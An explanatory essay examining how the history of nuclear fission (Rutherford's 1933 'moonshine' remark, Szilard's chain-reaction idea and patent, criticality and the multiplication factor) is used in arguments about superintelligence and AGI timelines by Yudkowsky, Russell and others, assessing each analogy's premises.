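# Nuclear fission analogies in warnings about superintelligence

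## What are the fission comparisons, and what must a reader know to follow them?

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as uranium's, into two large parts, which releases energy. Reactors and atomic bombs both use it. People who warn about superintelligent AI often draw comparisons with the history of fission, and so do some people who want to build AI faster. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed hopes of atomic power as "moonshine", and within twelve years the United States had exploded an atomic bomb. Some people cite this to argue that experts who now call human-level AI remote may be just as wrong. Another argument is that AI that builds better AI would grow the way a nuclear reaction grows when each nucleus that splits causes more than one other to split. People also compare the AI companies with the Manhattan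 Project, the American wartime programme that built the bomb, and the heads of those companies with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

Scholars of AI policy also draw heavily on nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that take lessons for AI from it. Many of these works concern treaties, inspections and deterrence, which belong to the age of nuclear arsenals. The comparisons above mostly concern an earlier stage, when people did not yet know whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible, how fast it would go or who would be responsible for it.

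### The physics

An atom has a small, heavy nucleus surrounded by light electrons. The nucleus consists of protons, which have a positive electric charge, and neutrons, which have none. The number of protons determines the element (hydrogen has one, uranium 92). Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons, and physicists call these variants isotopes. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which has 146 neutrons, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official US Department of Energy history (Gosling, 2010). About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which has three fewer neutrons and splits far more readily.

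The neutron matters because it has no charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. In the early 1930s physicists broke up nuclei by firing protons and other positively charged particles at them. A nucleus is also positively charged and repels such particles, and Gosling puts the rate of direct hits at roughly one in a million tries, so the method took huge amounts of energy. A nucleus is more likely to capture slow neutrons than fast ones because they spend longer near it.

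When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it may split into two roughly equal pieces. The products weigh slightly less than the original nucleus and neutron, and the missing mass becomes energy, in line with Einstein's formula E = mc². This energy is first the motion of the fragments, then heat. The fragments also release neutrons, and Weart's *Scientists with a secret* gives an average of about 2.5 per fission. One neutron therefore releases two or three others, and if those split further nuclei, which release neutrons of their own, the result is a chain reaction.

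The multiplication factor, k, determines whether the chain grows or dies. The University of Idaho's *Neutron multiplication factor*, a textbook chapter, defines k as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. This is roughly the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If a reaction starts with N fissions and k stays constant, there will be N × kⁿ fissions in the nth generation after the first.

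If k is 2, one fission causes two, those cause four, then eight, then sixteen. The tenth round has 1,024 fissions, and by the eightieth the running total exceeds 2 × 10²⁴, about the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. If k is 0.5, a thousand fissions cause 500, then 250, then 125, and the reaction dies out before the total reaches 2,000. A training text from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses less extreme values, 1.1 and 0.9. At 1.1, a hundred fissions per round become about 260 after ten rounds, and at 0.9 they shrink to about 35. At exactly 1, they stay at a hundred.

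Physicists call an assembly subcritical when k is below 1, critical when k is 1 and supercritical when k is above 1. Criticality is routine in a power station, although "going critical" sounds like the start of a disaster in everyday English. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Glossary* describes criticality as the state of the fuel during normal operation. Operators let k rise a little above 1 to raise the power and bring it back to 1 to hold the power steady, whereas a bomb needs k well above 1.

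Neutron losses lower k. Some neutrons are absorbed by nuclei that do not split, and others escape through the surface of the material. With 2.5 neutrons per fission, two in every five must cause another fission for the reaction to sustain itself. In March 1939, a group at Columbia University estimated a lower yield of about two neutrons per fission, which, as Weart recounts, made a chain reaction seem only barely possible.

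Neutron escape also explains why there is a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. Neutrons arise throughout the uranium but leave only through its surface. Doubling a sphere's width gives it eight times as much uranium but only four times as much surface, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. In a small piece of uranium-235, any chain reaction soon dies out. Adding enough of the same metal, with no other change, keeps the chain going. There is no single figure for the critical mass, because k depends on the shape of the assembly and on the kinds and arrangement of material in it (University of Liverpool teaching notes, 1999).

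The speed of the process depends on both the multiplication factor, k, which gives the growth per round, and the generation time, which is how long a round lasts. At k = 1.1, a tenfold increase takes about 24 rounds. That is about a fortieth of a second if each round lasts a thousandth of a second, or about two years if each round lasts a month.

A fast-growing chain reaction may not cause a large explosion, because the heat drives the material apart and the reaction stops. A bomb needs fast neutrons because, as Gosling notes, a chain reaction with slow neutrons might not get far before the metal blew itself apart, doing little damage.

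### The dates

The fission comparisons lean on a handful of events:

- 1932: James Chadwick, at Cambridge, identifies the neutron.
- 11 September 1933: Rutherford gives the "moonshine" talk in Leicester.
- 12 September 1933: Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, thinks of a nuclear chain reaction.
- December 1938: Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, discover fission in uranium.
- 2 December 1942: Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago runs the first reactor.
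- 16 July 1945: the Manhattan Project explodes the first atomic bomb in New Mexico, in the Trinity test.

The date of Rutherford's talk comes from *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report that *Nature* printed five days after the talk. Szilard's date is less certain, because the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* gives 12 September, while Szilard's recollection in *England 1933-1938* gives only the autumn of 1933. The last three dates are in the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*.

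How fast the history looks depends on where one starts counting. The Trinity test came almost twelve years after Rutherford's talk, but only about six and a half years after the discovery of fission. The first reactor came less than four years after that discovery. The longest single wait was before any of the engineering, during the five years when Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction but nobody knew of a material that would sustain one.

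### The AI terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. A possible route from one to the other is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI, which is then better at AI research. If this loop is fast and self-sustaining, the result is an intelligence explosion. The phrase goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which bibliographies date to either 1965 or 1966. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which is close to what people now mean by superintelligence. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent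 machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Despite this concern about control, the article opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, restates Good's idea as each generation of machines creating more intelligent machines in turn, which clearly resembles a chain reaction. But Good's argument establishes at most that machines can build more intelligent machines, not that each round of improvement would yield more than the last. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, summarises Good as expecting the gains to continue, because machines that had made themselves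 smarter would see further ways to improve. Diminishing returns could counteract this if the easy improvements come first and each later one takes more work, and no definition can settle which effect is stronger.

### How to judge an argument by analogy

In an argument by analogy, someone starts from two things that are alike in some known respects and concludes that a further feature of one, the source, also belongs to the other, the target. In the fission comparisons, the source is some piece of nuclear history and the target is AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) reports that nobody has found an acceptable formal rule for telling good analogical arguments from bad ones.

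Counting similarities is not enough to judge an analogy. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a borrowed example about swans and line segments. "Has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "has the same length as", among line segments. For example, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that lines of the same length do too, because the likeness, though real, has nothing to do with why swans flock.

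The philosopher Paul Bartha offers a more useful test, with two conditions. First, in the source, the features that match must be clearly connected to the feature the arguer wants to carry over. The connection may be a cause, a proof or a strong correlation. Second, the target must have no known difference that would break that connection. So one first finds out why the thing happened in the source, which shows which similarities the argument needs and which differences are harmless.

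A chain reaction in uranium runs away when k exceeds 1, so the comparison with AI depends on whether AI research has a quantity that behaves like k, and on how large it is. The comparison could fail if each improvement made the next one much harder to find, but the physical differences between software and uranium don't affect it. The Rutherford comparison is based on an eminent expert's denial, and its strength depends on whether denials of that sort tend to turn out false. The Manhattan Project comparison is harder to assess because people draw different conclusions from it. The case for a government crash programme for AI assumes that money and organisation can clear the obstacles, as they cleared many of the wartime ones. Comparing AI researchers' responsibility with Oppenheimer's assumes that the researchers have a similar knowledge of the danger and a similar power to act on it.

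An analogy also needs more support when it is used to draw a stronger conclusion. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, noted that metal points attract electricity in the laboratory, and proposed an experiment to see whether they also attract lightning. He knew of no cause connecting the twelve properties with this thirteenth one, but the parallel was good enough to justify a test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes arguments that aim only to show that an idea deserves investigation from arguments that aim to show it is probable to some degree. "Rutherford was wrong, so do not rule out AGI soon" is the first kind. "Rutherford was wrong, so AGI is probably close" is the second and needs much more support, but a writer can easily slide from one to the other within a paragraph.

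Scholars also use nuclear history in ways that are not arguments of this form. Hatz found that they draw on it for concepts for describing rivalry between states, for warnings about failed policies, and as a precedent that makes radical proposals respectable enough to discuss. None of these uses requires AI to resemble nuclear technology closely. Scholars can even learn from a difference, for example by working out that a policy that succeeded with nuclear weapons would fail with AI. Critics of the analogy often object that AI is a general-purpose technology used across the economy, whereas a nuclear weapon is a narrow military device. That is a serious objection to copying nuclear arms control for AI, but it has little bearing on whether advances in AI research could speed up further advances.

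## What did Rutherford and Szilard say and know in 1933?

Rutherford made the remark in Leicester on 11 September 1933, at the annual meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The press covered these meetings closely. Rutherford, who ran the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, reviewed 25 years of work on transmutation, the turning of one element into another by changing its nucleus. His warning about atomic power took up a few sentences. Reporters recorded them differently, and in some versions he made no prediction.

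### The wordings

*The Times* of London printed a paraphrase the next morning, which *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, reproduces. In it, Rutherford grants that a single reaction might release far more energy than the proton that caused it had supplied, but says that "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". He calls the method very poor and inefficient, and says that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power was talking moonshine. That last claim is broad, but everything before it is about one process, and a reader who had followed it would probably take the moonshine remark to be about that process too.

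The *New York Times* put the story on its front page the same day. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of reactions to the discovery of fission, quotes the newspaper's version of Rutherford's remark, in which anyone who says we can use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" is talking moonshine. A dealer's listing, Rare Newspapers' *Ernest Rutherford... nuclear physics*, shows that a subheading kept part of that limit, referring to moonshine in "the Talk at Present" of releasing power from matter.

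*Nature*'s report, *Atomic Transmutation*, includes the phrase "merest moonshine" without limiting the claim in time. But the phrase comes straight after a passage on firing intense streams of particles at low voltages, so the context again suggests that he meant a particular method. *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), a cabled report in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times, omits even that context. It ran under the words "A theory exploded" and reported that experiments had proved the hopes were moonshine. It also reported that Rutherford had split the atom into at least 80 constituents, presumably a garbling of the eighty-odd chemical elements he had mentioned, so it is poor evidence for his exact words.

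The most damaging version of Rutherford's statement is in the physicist A. S. Eve's 1939 biography of him. In Eve's account, Rutherford says that we cannot control atomic energy enough for it to have any commercial value, and adds, "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so."

The American qualifier changes the meaning of Rutherford's sentence a lot. With it, he correctly described the state of physics in 1933. Nobody had the means or the knowledge, and nobody would until the discovery of fission more than five years later. Szilard's idea does not refute this version, because he had no material to make it work. Eve's "ever" turns the sentence into a forecast about the whole future, and the first reactor ran nine years later.

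Rutherford may have said both things, since he could have worded the point more carefully at one moment in a long talk than at another. The qualifier sounds like him. Badash and colleagues quote a lecture of April 1914 in which he said that controlling the rate of radioactive decay "does not at present seem at all promising", and in 1936 he again limited a negative verdict to the present. But he had also been dismissing hopes of atomic energy for a long time. Time's *England's Intelligentsia* reported in 1923 that he had rejected the belief that breaking up the atom would yield an immense store of energy. He probably meant something stronger than "not yet" and weaker than "never".

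### Why the sums were right

The machine that caused the excitement belonged to two of Rutherford's staff, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton. In 1932 they used it to accelerate protons through a high voltage and fire them at lithium. When a proton entered a lithium nucleus, the nucleus broke into two helium nuclei, which flew apart at great speed.

Physicists measure these energies in electronvolts. One electronvolt is the energy a proton gains in crossing a gap of one volt. Cockcroft and Walton's apparatus could give protons 700,000 electronvolts, according to *Nature*'s report, but Oliphant and Rutherford (1933), in *Experiments on the transmutation of elements by protons*, noted that about 100,000 was enough to produce easily measurable effects. Each lithium reaction released about 17 million electronvolts, and the proton's speed made little difference to that figure.

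A single hit at 100,000 volts therefore released about 170 times the proton's energy. In May 1932 the British newspaper *Reynolds's* announced, on Rutherford's supposed authority, that mankind's electrical power might be "multiplied 160 times", as quoted in New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest*. That number probably came from the ratio for a single hit.

The error lies in counting only the protons that hit. Badash and colleagues put the success rate at one proton in a hundred million. For protons of one million electronvolts, the account looks like this:

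- Energy in: 100,000,000 protons × 1,000,000 electronvolts = 10¹⁴ electronvolts.
- Energy out: 1 reaction × 17,000,000 electronvolts = 1.7 × 10⁷ electronvolts.
- Return: 1.7 × 10⁷ ÷ 10¹⁴, or about one part in six million.

To break even at that voltage, one proton in 17 would have had to hit, even ignoring the power that the machine itself wasted. With Gosling's rounder figure of one hit in a million, the process would still have used almost sixty thousand times as much energy as it released. A lower voltage would not have helped much, because each proton would have needed less energy but fewer would have got into a nucleus.

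When American reporters asked other scientists for their views, the physicist I. I. Rabi and two chemists agreed with Rutherford about the technical limits. Ernest Lawrence, who was building accelerators at Berkeley, was unsure of eventual success but thought it "purely a matter of marksmanship", and said his laboratory would keep trying to hit more often.

In a lecture after the war, *Creative Intelligence and Society*, Szilard (1946) explained that a charged particle moving through matter loses energy as it knocks electrons off the atoms it passes, and that it nearly always stops before it meets a nucleus. Better aim would not help, because the particle loses this energy inside the target. The lithium reaction also could not sustain itself. It used up a proton and produced helium nuclei, so the experimenter had to supply every new proton.

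Rutherford was right about the method he was discussing, and still would be today. But the calculations could not rule out other methods.

### Did Rutherford believe it?

The neutron, which Rutherford's colleague Chadwick had identified the year before, was already a candidate for another method. In *Nature*'s account, the Leicester talk described neutrons as "a very powerful weapon of research" a few sentences before the "moonshine" remark.

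In *Atomic Energy is "Moonshine"*, the historian of science John Jenkin argues that Rutherford was well aware that neutrons might one day release nuclear energy. He also suggests that Rutherford's public denials were "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect of a devastating new weapon (quoted in *Advent calendar #23*). The first claim has much better support than the second.

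Rutherford had thought about the release of atomic energy well before 1933. In 1903 he joked to a colleague that a suitable detonator might start a wave of atomic disintegration through all matter. In 1916, during the First World War, he told a public meeting that he hoped nobody would learn to release the atom's energy until people had learned to live in peace. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes him as fearing an early release of this energy. Around 1930, at a Royal Society social event, he took aside Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, and told him that work on nuclear transformations might someday matter to the country's defence. Hankey took this as a serious intuition and later confirmed the story to a historian. Badash and colleagues think the remark could equally have been idle chatter.

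Rutherford gave the clearest statement in January 1936, in a lecture for the bicentenary of James Watt's birth. He repeated that accelerators used more energy than they released. Slow neutrons, which worked extraordinarily well at transforming nuclei, might change this, he said, but only if somebody learned to make large numbers of them using little energy. At the time, physicists commonly made neutrons by bombarding beryllium with helium nuclei from a radioactive source. Most of the helium nuclei missed the beryllium nuclei, so the energy that neutrons saved at the target was wasted in producing them.

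This lecture supports Jenkin's first claim but weakens his second. If Rutherford had wanted to hide the neutron route, he probably wouldn't have pointed it out in a public lecture that *Nature* then printed. He had also dismissed the danger in private, where he had no public to mislead. In a 1922 letter, he told the chemist Arthur Smithells not to be alarmed about atomic disintegration. If it were feasible, he wrote, it should have happened long ago on a planet this old, and "I sleep quite soundly at nights." He may have changed his mind after the discovery of the neutron, and Jenkin's argument is about his later pronouncements. Still, irritation with stories like the one in *Reynolds's* seems enough to explain the Leicester remark, and Badash and colleagues favour this explanation.

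### The traffic light

Leo Szilard had done no work in nuclear physics when he read about Rutherford's speech. He had left Berlin soon after the Reichstag fire of February 1933 and was living in London, where he had helped find posts for scholars fleeing Germany. In 1932 he had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), in which atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities, but at the time he regarded it only as fiction.

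Rutherford's remark annoyed Szilard. Experts who declared something impossible tended to do so, according to *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard*, a memoir by Anderson, a physicist who worked with both men. Szilard was waiting for a traffic light in Southampton Row, wondering whether Rutherford was right, when he thought of the neutron. Because it has no charge, it does not lose energy to electrons and can keep moving until it meets a nucleus with which it can react. If some element emitted two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could keep a reaction going by itself.

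A chain reaction would also have met the condition Rutherford set in 1936. It would make its own neutrons, so the experimenter would need to supply energy only to produce the first few.

The date of Szilard's idea is much less certain than popular accounts suggest. Richard Rhodes, in *Chapter 1 Moonshine* of his history of the bomb, puts it on Tuesday 12 September, the morning the papers carried the speech. Bernstein (1987), in *Leo Szilard*, says only "one day in September 1933". Szilard's own 1946 lecture gives October, but then says that the meeting had taken place a week or two earlier, which would make it late September. His later recollections allow any date from August to October. Rhodes says he was crossing the street at Russell Square, while *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb*, a UC San Diego exhibit drawn from his papers, places him at High Holborn but says that nobody knows the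 exact spot. Scientific American's *Leo Szilárd, a traffic light and a slice of nuclear history* says he attended the lecture, though Szilard always said that he had read about it.

At some point Szilard also went to Cambridge and proposed a different chain reaction to Rutherford. Helium nuclei would knock protons out of light elements, and the protons would split lithium into more helium nuclei. Because every link in that chain was a charged particle, subject to the losses just described, the multiplication factor would have been a tiny fraction of 1. Rutherford was so astonished that he complained to the first person he met in the corridor. Szilard told his friend Edward Teller that he had been "thrown out of Rutherford's office". Badash and colleagues place this visit before the walk in Southampton Row and think it may have turned Szilard from charged particles to neutrons. If they have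 the order right, the neutron idea cannot have come on the morning after the speech, and the story that Szilard refuted Rutherford overnight needs some revision. Rutherford would also have been right about the first scheme Szilard brought him.

### What the patent contained

Szilard filed his first patent application in the spring of 1934. He developed the text that became British patent GB630,726 between June 1934 and April 1935. He assigned the patent to the Admiralty to keep it secret, and the Patent Office did not publish it until 1949.

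The general claim at the front is sound. It is that a chain reaction could release nuclear energy if particles with no positive charge, roughly as heavy as a proton or some multiple of that, formed its links. The trouble starts with the examples. The main one is a chain that alternates between carbon and beryllium:

carbon-12 + double neutron → carbon-13 + neutron

beryllium-9 + neutron → beryllium-8 + double neutron

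In Szilard's proposed chain, a carbon nucleus absorbs two neutrons stuck together and releases one. A beryllium nucleus absorbs that neutron and releases another pair, which goes back to the carbon. No stable double neutron is known, and Szilard had no evidence of one. The final version of the patent added heavier clusters and wrongly stated that a chain had to involve two kinds of neutron, when fission needs only ordinary single ones.

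If the double neutron did exist, each full cycle would start and end with one, so the multiplication factor could not exceed 1, and any escaping neutron would pull it below 1. The carbon step would release about 5 million electronvolts and the beryllium step would absorb about 1.7 million, leaving about 3.3 million per cycle. That is much more than burning coal releases per atom, but only about a sixtieth of what one fission releases.

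The patent does include a reaction that multiplies:

beryllium-9 + neutron → beryllium-8 + neutron + neutron

To sustain a chain, a reaction must supply the energy it needs as well as multiply neutrons. This reaction turns one neutron into two, but it absorbs 1.67 million electronvolts each time, which the incoming neutron has to supply. If that neutron starts with 6 million electronvolts and the two new neutrons share the remainder equally, each gets about 2.2 million. Each can then cause one more reaction, which leaves four neutrons with about a quarter of a million electronvolts apiece, too little to cause another.

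This mistake had some basis in published data. The atomic masses physicists published in 1934 made beryllium look heavier than the pieces it could break into, which implied that splitting it would release energy. Physicists later found that the published mass of helium was wrong and that beryllium is stable.

After the examples, Szilard described a power plant with a source of neutrons, a mass of reacting material, a heat exchanger and a turbine. He did not know what the reacting material was, but in an earlier application, of March 1934, he had suggested uranium and thorium as possible materials for chains of ordinary single neutrons. He suggested them because both spontaneously emit helium nuclei, which showed that they were unstable. He was right about uranium, but his argument was poor, because many elements do the same and cannot sustain a chain reaction. In 1946 he admitted that he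 "had no conception" of uranium breaking into two roughly equal pieces.

The Soviet theorist Lev Landau recognized the same condition as Szilard. Asked in 1934 whether nuclear energy was science fiction, he replied that it looked that way with charged particles, but that if anyone found a reaction that was started by neutrons and released more of them, "one is all set". No one yet knew which element would react this way.

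### Were his colleagues wrong to ignore him?

Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that the physicists who took no interest in Szilard's idea were neither fools nor unimaginative. The patent amounted to the claim that if a neutron can set off some process that yields more neutrons, a chain reaction could release a lot of energy. Nobody in 1934 knew of such a process, and no experiment supported Szilard's guesses about one. Wellerstein accepts that contemporaries could reasonably see Szilard as "kind of a crank". He thinks Szilard looks like a visionary now because we know about fission and can pick out the parts of the patent that fit it.

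A specialist on Szilard's life disputed this in an online exchange with Wellerstein. His best point is that the physicists who turned Szilard down had not read the patent applications, so the double neutrons cannot have put them off. They rejected the idea because they did not believe nature worked that way. He also argued that heavier clusters of neutrons were respectable speculation, since Rutherford himself had proposed them in 1920. He added that the patent did foresee a bomb, because Szilard wrote that he could produce an explosion if the material was thicker than a critical value. Everyone else was wrong about uranium too. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome split it in 1934 by bombarding it with neutrons, but thought they had made new heavy elements.

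Wellerstein replied that this gives Szilard credit for whatever he got right, by logic or by luck, and excuses what he got wrong. That criticism seems correct about the patent as a design, which would not have worked. An engineer at the Admiralty who read it in 1935 had no reason to build anything.

The specialist has a stronger case on whether to run the experiment. Szilard wanted to test all 92 elements, including uranium, for neutron emission. He asked the chemist Chaim Weizmann for £2,000 to do it but never got the money. A sponsor could have thought the test worth funding without believing a chain reaction was likely, as long as it seemed possible and the test was cheap. By 1935 Szilard suspected uranium in particular because it showed isomerism, in which nuclei with the same make-up behave differently. The survey may still have failed. Wellerstein points out that Szilard was not an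 especially clever experimentalist and did not plan to begin with uranium, and that far better experimenters had already looked at uranium and misread it. But they were looking for new radioactive elements, whereas Szilard would have been looking for extra neutrons, which fission produces.

Retellings often skip the years that followed. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the danger of superintelligence, passes quickly from the street crossing to Fermi's 1939 estimate of a 10 per cent chance. In between, as Szilard learned more nuclear physics, his faith in a chain reaction shrank almost to nothing. He joked in 1946 that he had been turning into an expert, "a man who knows what cannot be done". Indium, his last promising candidate, failed, and on 21 December 1938 he asked the Admiralty in a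 letter to withdraw the patent. Anderson dates Hahn and Strassmann's discovery of fission to the following day. The news took about a month to reach Szilard in America, and on 26 January 1939 he cabled London to disregard his letter.

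## How is the moonshine story used against the claim that AGI is far off?

People who warn about AI usually shorten these events to a dismissal, an insight the next day and a bomb. Their conclusion, the moonshine argument, is that nobody should feel reassured when an expert says AGI is far off. But writers have used the story for several purposes, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used it early on, was not arguing about dates.

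### The tellings

Yudkowsky tells the story in a chapter on AI for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (draft, Yudkowsky 2006; published, Yudkowsky 2008). He is answering people who thought an intelligence explosion implausible because AI research had always been slow. He points out that physicists took years to build the first reactor, but once it was running, the reaction went at the speed of neutrons. Similarly, he argues, we can infer little from the pace of research about how fast a finished AI would improve itself. He uses Rutherford mainly to set up this contrast, and his argument depends on a threshold that self-improvement might cross, as a reactor does when it goes critical.

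In the chapter, Yudkowsky writes that in 1933 it took "laborious hours and weeks" to fission a handful of nuclei, but fission was not discovered until 1938. The mistake makes the reactor look like a faster version of the lithium experiments in Rutherford's laboratory, but the reactor relied on a different process.

Elsewhere in the chapter, Yudkowsky uses nuclear energy to answer people who had told him that a safe, "Friendly" AI was impossible. He argues that "you cannot do this" is a claim about every method anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample refutes it. One of his examples is the claim that nobody can get useful energy from nuclear reactions.

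Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, used the moonshine story against long forecasts in November 2014. He did so in a discussion of *The Myth Of AI* (2014) on the website Edge. In that piece, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that fear of AI taking over was a kind of religious thinking. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who also took part in the discussion, had just told readers to relax in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). Brooks wrote that programs could pick out images of cats but did not know what a cat was and had no goals of their own. He thought that with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard in thirty years, but that an AI capable of malice would take "most likely, centuries". He also cited a review of 95 past predictions of human-level AI, in which experts had done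 no better than anyone else. He concluded that people were just guessing, which seems inconsistent with his own prediction of centuries.

Russell's reply, *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), opens with Szilard going home on 3 March 1939, after an experiment with uranium, convinced that the world was headed for grief. It then returns to Rutherford's speech and Szilard's walk. Russell concludes that the time between an authoritative "impossible" and the insight that overturns it can sometimes be measured "not in centuries, as Rod Brooks suggests, but in hours". The "hours" depend on an uncertain date for the walk, and cover only the time between the speech and the idea. The uranium experiment came five and a half years after the speech. Russell describes it as a demonstration of fission, but other physicists had already demonstrated fission. The experiment showed Szilard that fission releases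 the neutrons his idea needed.

Russell wrote that none of this proved AI would end the world, and that no proof was needed, only a convincing argument for "a more-than-infinitesimal possibility". He argued for that possibility separately, on the grounds that it is hard to give a machine objectives that cover everything people care about. He asked the field to aim for AI that is provably aligned with human values, but did not want to regulate basic research. In response to the same Edge discussion, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, denied that its case assumed exponential progress in AI. Russell, too, was unimpressed by blunt appeals to Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power. The moonshine story fits this view because it is about a break in the trend.

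In a later podcast interview, Russell also suggested that physicists had refused to believe in atomic weapons because they did not want them to be possible, and that AI researchers had a similar reason to deny that their work might be dangerous. That may be true of some AI researchers, but it is hard to show that Rutherford had this motive, because his calculations were correct.

Russell did not think AGI was close. In *Human Compatible* (2019), which the economist Robin Hanson quotes at length in *Russell's Human Compatible* on Overcoming Bias, he gives a timeline of about eighty years and calls it more conservative than the typical AI researcher's. He writes that superintelligence could arrive suddenly if it needed only one conceptual breakthrough, but that it needs several, so there is probably "some breathing space". He was wary of giving dates in public. In *Can artificial superintelligence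 match its hype?*, Dihal (2020) retells Russell's story of a private meeting where he loosely guessed that superintelligence would come within his children's lifetime. He stressed that this was off the record, but a newspaper article appeared within two hours.

On the website for their 2025 book, If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the story with Enrico Fermi as the doubter instead of Rutherford. Fermi's first response to the idea of a chain reaction was "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said there was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a few people can sometimes see a drastic change coming before everyone else, and that even a great expert's first intuition about it may be worthless. They reject the moral that every remote danger deserves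 attention, because some are too unlikely.

Yudkowsky and Soares also ask what physical argument Fermi had for his doubt, and suspect that he had none. Some people have defended him by pointing out that the Earth had not already blown itself up in such a cascade. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that engineers can arrange atoms in ways that nature does not. A better defence is that the conversation took place early in 1939, before anyone had measured how many neutrons fission releases, so Fermi's 10 per cent was a guess about a number nobody knew. Choosing Fermi also changes the story, because he listened to Szilard and went along with his wish for secrecy while still doubting that a chain reaction would work.

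The journalist Tom Chivers used the story in UnHerd in 2025 to ask what an ordinary reader should have believed in the early 1930s. The chemist Frederick Soddy thought that atoms could power cities or destroy them, and Rutherford did not. Chivers argues that a layman couldn't tell who was right and so should have been uncertain, and that it is frightening to be uncertain whether cities might be destroyed. He thinks the same is true of AI, though he expects that we will probably survive it. He credits Rutherford with the lithium experiment that Cockcroft and Walton performed, and says Szilard had his idea "literally the day after" the speech. Accounts unrelated to AI, including *Splitting the atom before the atom had been split* (2024), shorten the story in the same way, so AI writers did not invent the shortened version.

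Yudkowsky, Russell and Chivers all quote Rutherford without the words "at present", which the *New York Times* printed. But Chivers explains why Rutherford's method wasted energy, so his readers can see what Rutherford was dismissing.

### Three claims and their premises

The story is used to support three claims, and each needs different premises. The most cautious is that an expert's dismissal does not show AGI to be impossible:

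1. The leading authority on the nucleus dismissed atomic power.
2. Atomic power was possible all the same.
3. People who dismiss AGI are also judging by the methods they know, and cannot point to a law of nature that forbids it.

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke made this a rule. According to his First Law, a distinguished but elderly scientist is very probably wrong when he calls something impossible and almost certainly right when he calls something possible. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) applies the part about possibility to *Human Compatible*, half in jest, and concludes that we should listen to Russell.

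The third premise is hard to deny, but few AI researchers had called AGI impossible, and Brooks had only called it remote. Russell's 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, adapted from his book, cites a report from Stanford's AI100 project as an example of the claim that it is impossible. The report said that superhuman robots were probably not possible. As far as Russell knew, serious AI researchers had never said so publicly before.

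A bolder claim is that the decisive idea can come soon after the dismissal, which is the one Russell used against Brooks:

1. Szilard had his idea within hours, or at most weeks, of the speech.
2. Atomic power had been waiting for that idea.
3. AGI is also waiting for an idea, which somebody could have at any time, and does not need decades of gradual work.
4. Experts cannot tell when such an idea is near.

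In his chapter, Yudkowsky illustrates the third premise by imagining that lumps of enriched uranium, each too small to go critical, had powered cars and ships all over the world before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. He argues that computers are already everywhere, so only missing knowledge separates us from dangerous AI.

The history fits poorly with the second premise, because Szilard's idea was no use until fission was discovered. The third premise fits poorly with Russell's own guess, in the interview, that superhuman AI needed about half a dozen breakthroughs, since six are much less likely than one to arrive overnight. The fourth premise also allows for a long wait. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls the missing breakthroughs "inherently unpredictable" and quotes John McCarthy, a founder of AI, who said in 1977 that success would take "five to 500 years".

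The last claim is about what to do. It holds that preparation should start before experts agree that AGI is near:

1. AGI could do enormous harm if it arrived before anyone knew how to control it.
2. The chance that it will arrive within a few decades is not negligible.
3. Learning to control it may take longer than the warning that expert agreement would give.
4. Useful work on control can start now.

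Rutherford's mistake is relevant only to the second and third premises. It suggests that experts may realize late, or not at all, that a technology is coming. If experts agree that AGI is coming ten years before it arrives, and preparation takes twenty years, anyone who waits for them to agree will start preparing ten years too late.

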